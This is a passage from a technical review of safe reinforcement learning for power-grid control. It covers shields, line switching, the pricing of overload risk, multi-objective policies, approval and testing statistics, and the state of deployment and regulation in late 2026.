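| Plain policy | 50 | 121% | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| Shield only | 158 | 114% | 23.6 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 98% | 0 |
| Hierarchy and shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 | 87% | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the shield tripled survival but did not keep lines within their limits. An outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and a shield that replaces bad actions with no action cannot relieve the overload. The full system survived every step with only one veto in four episodes, so its policy must have proposed mostly acceptable actions. The outage test omits the hierarchy-only variant, so it is unclear how much of this result came from the hierarchy.

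The large-grid test provides little evidence about safety, since all four variants survived all 200 steps with an average peak loading below 100%. Malik treats the lower peaks as better, and they do leave more room for the next outage. But the study doesn't include an N-1 check or measure operating cost, so the value of lowering the peak from 98% to 87% is unknown.

These figures also do not support Malik's conclusion that safety-only methods are overly conservative. By the study's own measure, the distance between peak loading and the limit, the full system was the most conservative of the four on the large grid. The shield-only variant used more of the lines' capacity. On the small grid, its weakness was blocking bad actions without finding good ones. The evidence is also limited, since each test ran only five to 30 short episodes, while the L2RPN contests tested on whole weeks and RL2Grid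 on months.

### Learning and optimisation for line switching

On small grids, an optimiser can find the best lines to open, so a learned controller's choices can be compared with the best solution. Abiala, Sang and Gerdes (2026) made this comparison in *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching*, using a 24-node network with 38 lines and 32 generators. The aim was to reduce generation costs by opening at most five lines.

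The learner first imitated the optimiser's solutions and then continued training with soft actor-critic. Each type of limit had its own multiplier, and the team froze the multipliers once their values had settled. One policy covered all switching budgets (the number of lines the controller may open). The table shows averages over 100 demand levels.

| Lines it may open | Saving with the learned policy | Share of the optimal saving | Time for the optimiser |
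|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,500 | 88% | 357 ms |
| 2 | $8,200 | 97% | 448 ms |
| 3 | $8,500 | 89% | 532 ms |
| 4 | $7,900 | 78% | 641 ms |
| 5 | $7,900 | 77% | 726 ms |

The learned policy came close to the optimum when it could open two lines, but missed possible savings when it could open four or five. Its savings fell from $8,500 to $7,900 as the budget grew. A larger budget should never reduce savings, because a controller that may open five lines can still open just three. With a budget of five, the policy opened only two or three lines on average. It mostly chose lines that help at many demand levels and missed the less common choices that suit particular conditions.

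The policy took about 1.4 ms per decision, 249 to 547 times faster than the optimiser. The speed has little practical value on this network, since the optimiser also finished in under a second. It could matter on much larger grids, because the number of switching combinations grows rapidly with grid size. But the policy is trained on the optimiser's solutions, and generating them already took most of the 73 minutes of preparation.

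Abiala and colleagues call the learned solutions feasible but report no violation figures, and multipliers alone do not guarantee that every limit holds. During training, a line can be partly open in the flow calculation, and the program rounds it to open or closed afterwards. A penalty discourages these partly open values, but rounding can still change the flows. An engineer would need to recalculate the flows with the final switch positions before accepting the savings.

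The optimiser enforces its model's line limits only for the grid with all remaining lines working, and neither method has to account for a further outage. As the example with lines A and B showed, opening a line can both lower costs and remove the N-1 reserve, so some of these savings might disappear under the N-1 rule that real operators follow.

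## Choosing the operating point and approving a controller

Every controller requires a choice between using more capacity and reducing risk, like the choice between cheaper generation and the N-1 reserve. A smaller safety margin, a lower violation penalty or a larger violation budget lets the controller use more capacity but increases the risk of overload. The best setting depends on the costs of an overload and of unused capacity, and training cannot determine either cost.

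### Putting a price on each side

Suppose the controller in the running example overloads the 100 kW transformer by 10 kW for an hour to charge the cars faster. Wang, McKenna and colleagues put the cost of a new 100 kVA transformer at about $15,600, including installation. In the loading guide of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, normal insulation life is 180,000 hours at 110 °C, so an hour of normal ageing costs about 9 cents. If the overload raises the transformer's hottest spot from 110 to 120 °C for that hour, it uses up 1.7 extra hours of life, which costs 15 cents, or 1.5 cents per kWh of overload.

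The benefit is 10 kWh of charging that would otherwise have to wait. A driver whose car is parked until morning loses nothing by waiting, so for that car even 1.5 cents is too much to pay. For a driver about to leave, the price grid companies pay for energy at busy hours is one guide to what the charging is worth. Wang (2026), in *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation*, reports that car owners at a charging station in Chengdu received 2 or 3 yuan for each kWh they fed back during summer peaks. At the lower rate, about $0.30 per kWh, the 10 kWh is worth $3, or 20 times the cost of the ageing.

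The risk of failure matters much more than ageing. Suppose a failure forces an early replacement and leaves the houses without their 60 kW for eight hours, an outage the households would pay $10 per kWh to avoid. The failure then costs $20,400. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the cost of a kWh of overload divided by the $0.30 value of a delivered kWh, and the best chance of overload is $1/\lambda$, as derived earlier. The table uses the same uncertain headroom as before, with a mean of 40 kW and a standard deviation of 5 kW.

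| Chance that a 10 kWh overload destroys the transformer | Cost per kWh of overload | Best chance of overload | Power for the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.22 | No limit | Full power |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.06 | 15% | 34.7 kW |
| 1 in 100 | $20.42 | 1.5% | 29.1 kW |

The best margin ranges from zero to 10.9 kW, depending on a probability that is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. By comparison, tripling the value of an outage raises the cost of a failure by only about half. The first row should not be taken literally. It assumes that costs rise in proportion to the overload, but large overloads do disproportionate damage, so a real controller would need a cap even in that case.

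The same calculation applies to solar power and transmission lines. Vassallo and colleagues' voltage-only controller curtailed 18 MWh more than another controller that also stayed within the limits. At €50 per MWh, the lost energy was worth about €900 over eight months, or €45 per customer. The solar owners bear this loss unless the network company compensates them. On transmission lines, caution adds redispatch costs, which were €6,000 an hour in the earlier example.

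### Limits that are not for sale

There are good reasons to keep some limits out of this calculation. The driver gains $3 of charging, but the neighbour who loses power never agreed to the trade. On transmission networks an overload can spread, and nobody can estimate the chance of a regional blackout well enough to multiply it by a cost. A fixed limit is also easier to audit and harder to relax when more capacity would be convenient. Su and colleagues write that most power-system constraints must hold at every instant, although operators may permit brief excesses over certain voltage and line limits.

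The usual reply is that every margin already implies a price. In the running example, a 5% chance of overload is the best choice only if a kWh of overload costs $6. With the figures above, that price means about one in 340 of the 10 kWh overloads destroys the transformer. A 0.1% chance implies a price of $300 per kWh and a failure in about one in seven overloads. An operator who finds those last figures absurdly high has either set the margin too high or has another reason for it, which they should write down.

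A fixed limit does imply a price for violations, but nobody has to trade at that price. Pricing works well for gradual damage that falls mainly on the equipment's owner, such as transformer ageing. Fixed limits are better when a failure can spread or the law sets the limit. Calculating the implied price is still useful in those cases, because it can reveal that several people have each added a safety margin without knowing about the others.

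### Several policies to choose from

An operator may want one setting for a new transformer and a different one for a transformer near the end of its life. The most direct solution is to train and keep several policies with different penalties. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues trained such a set, with overload penalties from 10 to 2,000. Each policy takes time to train and approve, so it helps to choose the penalties well.

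*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice. The method first trains a policy for each objective alone. It then calculates the weights at which the best existing policies tie, trains a new policy at the weights where the possible improvement is largest, and repeats. In the running example, an overload weight of 2 gives 40 kW of charging with 2.0 kW of expected overload, and a weight of 1,000 gives 24.5 kW with almost none. These two policies score equally at a weight of about 7.8. Training at that weight adds a policy between them, with 34.3 kW of charging and 0.32 kW of expected overload.

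The team, which includes engineers from the transmission operators 50Hertz and TenneT, tested the method in Grid2Op on a network with five substations. The objectives were spare line capacity, a layout close to normal and infrequent switching. Under simulated line outages, the resulting policies were 30% more successful at preventing grid failure than a policy trained on a single objective. Part of this gain may come from selection, because the team picked the longest-surviving policy from each set, while the single-objective method had only one candidate per run. The test data also contained only two week-long scenarios.

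El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, train one agent and leave the trade-off between peak loading and the number of layout changes to a planning step. They used historical data from a TenneT grid with 1,338 power lines. The agent proposes a substation layout for each hour of the next day. For each permitted number of layout changes, the planner then finds the switching times that give the lowest peak loading after any single outage. It discards every plan that another plan beats on both counts, and the operator receives the remaining options within four to seven minutes.

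On more than 75% of 181 later days, at least one plan kept the grid within its limits after any single outage. A set of fixed layouts designed by experts did worse. The simulation used a linear flow model that leaves out voltage, so operators would have to recheck a plan before using it.

### One policy with an adjustable setting

A single policy can also take the setting as an input, written $\pi(a\mid s,\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is a violation budget or a set of weights. The policy is trained on many values of $\kappa$, and the operator chooses one at run time. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that such a policy adapted even to budgets it had not been trained on.

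That ability has limits. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a simpler policy that imitates recorded behaviour at a given budget. The policy adapted fairly well to budgets within the range of the records, but when the budget exceeded that range, violations rose sharply in one simulated task and rewards fell significantly in others. An operator who moves the setting outside the tested range could therefore get more violations or lower rewards.

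*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to energy storage, with a penalty for discharging as the second objective. The operator could put more weight on cost when prices peak and more on equipment life when the equipment is under stress. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead adds the remaining violation budget to the state. If the transformer may have 1 kWh of overload a day and has had 0.6 kWh by 6 p.m., the policy acts on a remaining budget of 0.4 kWh. The method also rules out actions that might leave too little budget for the rest of the day, using a separate estimate made in advance for every possible budget.

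Changing the margin of a run-time filter is simpler still. Malik trains the policy on reward alone, with no violation signal, and keeps the shield separate, so an operator could change the shield's 98% threshold without retraining. A much stricter threshold would probably block more of the policy's proposed actions, including some that would have relieved an overload.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) resets the filter's threshold at each step based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and other information about the situation. With 0.4 kWh left at 6 p.m. and 24 quarter-hours to go, an even split would allow 0.017 kWh per step, or an overload of 0.07 kW. If the filter predicts each step's overload correctly, the total can't exceed the budget on any day. A CMDP does not guarantee this.

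The grid studies among these balance line loading against switching, or energy cost against battery use. None lets the operator trade overload directly against undelivered energy or curtailment, so the price sweep by Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues remains the closest example of that trade-off. A policy with ten settings is in effect ten controllers, so each setting needs its own test.

### An approval procedure

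The tests in the three worked cases suggest the following order:

1. Check that the limits matter in the test, by running one controller that does nothing and another that uses full power.
2. Compare the controller with a simple rule behind the same filter. At the small charging site, this comparison removed most of the apparent advantage of learning.
3. Stress the ratings, the demand and the sensors. Lines at 85% of their rating and 15% more demand, as in the tests by Pan and colleagues, are a reasonable start. Then add late, missing and wrong readings.
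4. Write down the stopping conditions and the fallback before the trial begins, and test the fallback too.
5. Run the controller in shadow mode, where it receives live data but engineers only record its commands.
6. Let it advise an operator, who decides whether to act.
7. Give it control of a small area with the filter on, and expand from there.

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) is a useful example for the third step. A classifier predicts congestion on a real low-voltage network layout, and a learned policy decides how much power to curtail. The tests add errors to the grid model and noise to the measurements. They score violations and curtailment together, which exposes a controller that stays safe under bad data only by curtailing more. Su and colleagues also warn about late commands, lost messages and worn equipment. They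 suggest having controllers forecast the grid's state to allow for known delays, and having devices confirm each command they receive.

For the transformer in the running example, the stopping conditions might be an overload above 10 kW, a meter reading more than 15 minutes old, or filter corrections in more than 5% of steps. The fallback might be round-robin charging with a projection, or a fixed low charging power if the meter has failed.

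Shadow mode reveals bad data and delays but not the consequences of the controller's decisions. If the existing rule charges a car at 6 p.m. that the new controller would have left until midnight, the test doesn't show what would have happened that evening with the car still uncharged. In the advisory stage, an operator who accepts almost every suggestion is no longer an independent check, so the log should include rejections and the reasons for them. Approval should restart from the first step whenever the policy is retrained or the network changes.

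### What a clean test proves

Suppose a controller has the same chance $p$ of a violation every day, independently of other days. The chance of $n$ clean days in a row is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, a test without violations rules out only those values of $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean days in the test | Highest daily chance not ruled out | Violating days per year at that rate |
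|---|---|---|
| 31 | 9.2% | 34 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11 |
| 365 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

A test of 100 days without a violation is therefore compatible with 11 violating days a year, and it doesn't show how large those violations could be. The formula also holds only if future days resemble the test days. El Manyari and colleagues' planner found a workable plan for all 31 test days drawn from the same period as its training data, but it failed up to a quarter of the time on the 181 later days. Based on the 31 clean days, the formula would have put the failure rate at no more than 9%.

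Researchers often train several policies and test them all on the same days. Five policies and 100 days give 500 results, but an evening that is hard for one policy is probably hard for the others. If $m$ policies share $n$ test days and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same day, the results are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mn}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent days. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 results count as 167 days. A clean test then leaves a daily chance of up to 1.8%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent days.

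Extra training runs give better evidence of whether training reliably produces a good controller, but five is a small number. If all five are clean, up to 45% of future runs could still turn out badly. In the district test by Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, one of the five policies caused both overloads. An operator installs only one policy, so the days on which that policy was tested matter most.

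Engineers can learn more from the same number of test days by choosing days when a violation is possible. If the houses draw less than 50 kW and the cars can draw at most 50 kW, no command can overload a 100 kW transformer, so there is no need to test on such days. If violations are possible on only 5% of the days in a year, testing 100 of those days without a violation puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on the violation rate across all days. With randomly chosen days, the same bound would require about 2,000 days without a violation.

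### Practice and rules in late 2026

Learned policies control some energy equipment, but the deployments Su and colleagues list are all in single plants or buildings, and none controls the flows on a shared network. One system tunes four gas turbines in Dubai. Another ran the cooling at two commercial facilities and saved about 9% and 13% of the energy. In Google's data centres, a local control system checks each proposed cooling action before carrying it out. A policy trained with a Lagrangian method is used at four Chinese coal plants and raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52% in trials of 60 to 90 minutes.

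Su and colleagues consider learned control unsuitable for protection relays, which must react within milliseconds, and for core grid dispatch, because it may occasionally breach a limit. They recommend starting with microgrids, buildings and demand response, and moving to regional grids later. They write that regulators typically want strong guarantees, thorough validation and decisions that people can interpret, all of which current methods struggle to provide.

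The grid operator PJM, which runs the transmission grid in much of the eastern United States, describes a similar boundary. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," writes Khan (2026), its chief strategy officer, in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*. PJM already uses an AI tool to review applications for new grid connections, and Khan sees further uses in forecasting, outage planning and assessing the health of transformers.

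In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT likewise presents machine learning as support for operators' decisions. ERCOT is also working with MIT on planning new connections, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026). *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from the industry research institute EPRI, describes tools that help staff with alarms, weather and planning studies, including an alarm assistant that now also suggests basic actions. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US energy department is funding tools for grid operations and real-time operator support.

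China may be going further. Wang describes a platform, launched in July 2026, that handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading for a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan. Wang does not explain how the platform makes dispatch decisions or whether staff approve them, so it is not clear evidence of learned control.

Learned control of transmission lines is still at the research stage. Staff from the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz worked with Marchesini and colleagues on the RL2Grid benchmark. Jendrian (2026) presented work on reinforcement learning for grid operation, with a software demonstration, at an industry conference in September 2026.

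US guidance is mostly general. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills summarises the federal cybersecurity agency's four principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The first two are to understand the technology and to consider whether to use it. New York State has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

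The European Union has more specific rules, but they do not apply yet. Annex III of its AI Act treats safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk systems. The obligations for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The original date was 2 August 2026.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments that delayed the rules also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, functions that only assist users or optimise performance no longer automatically count as high-risk if their failure creates no health or safety risk. A tool that suggests charging schedules may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but a controller that could black out a street has a weaker case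 for exemption. If the controller's operator relies on a learned filter to prevent overloads, the filter itself may count as a safety component.
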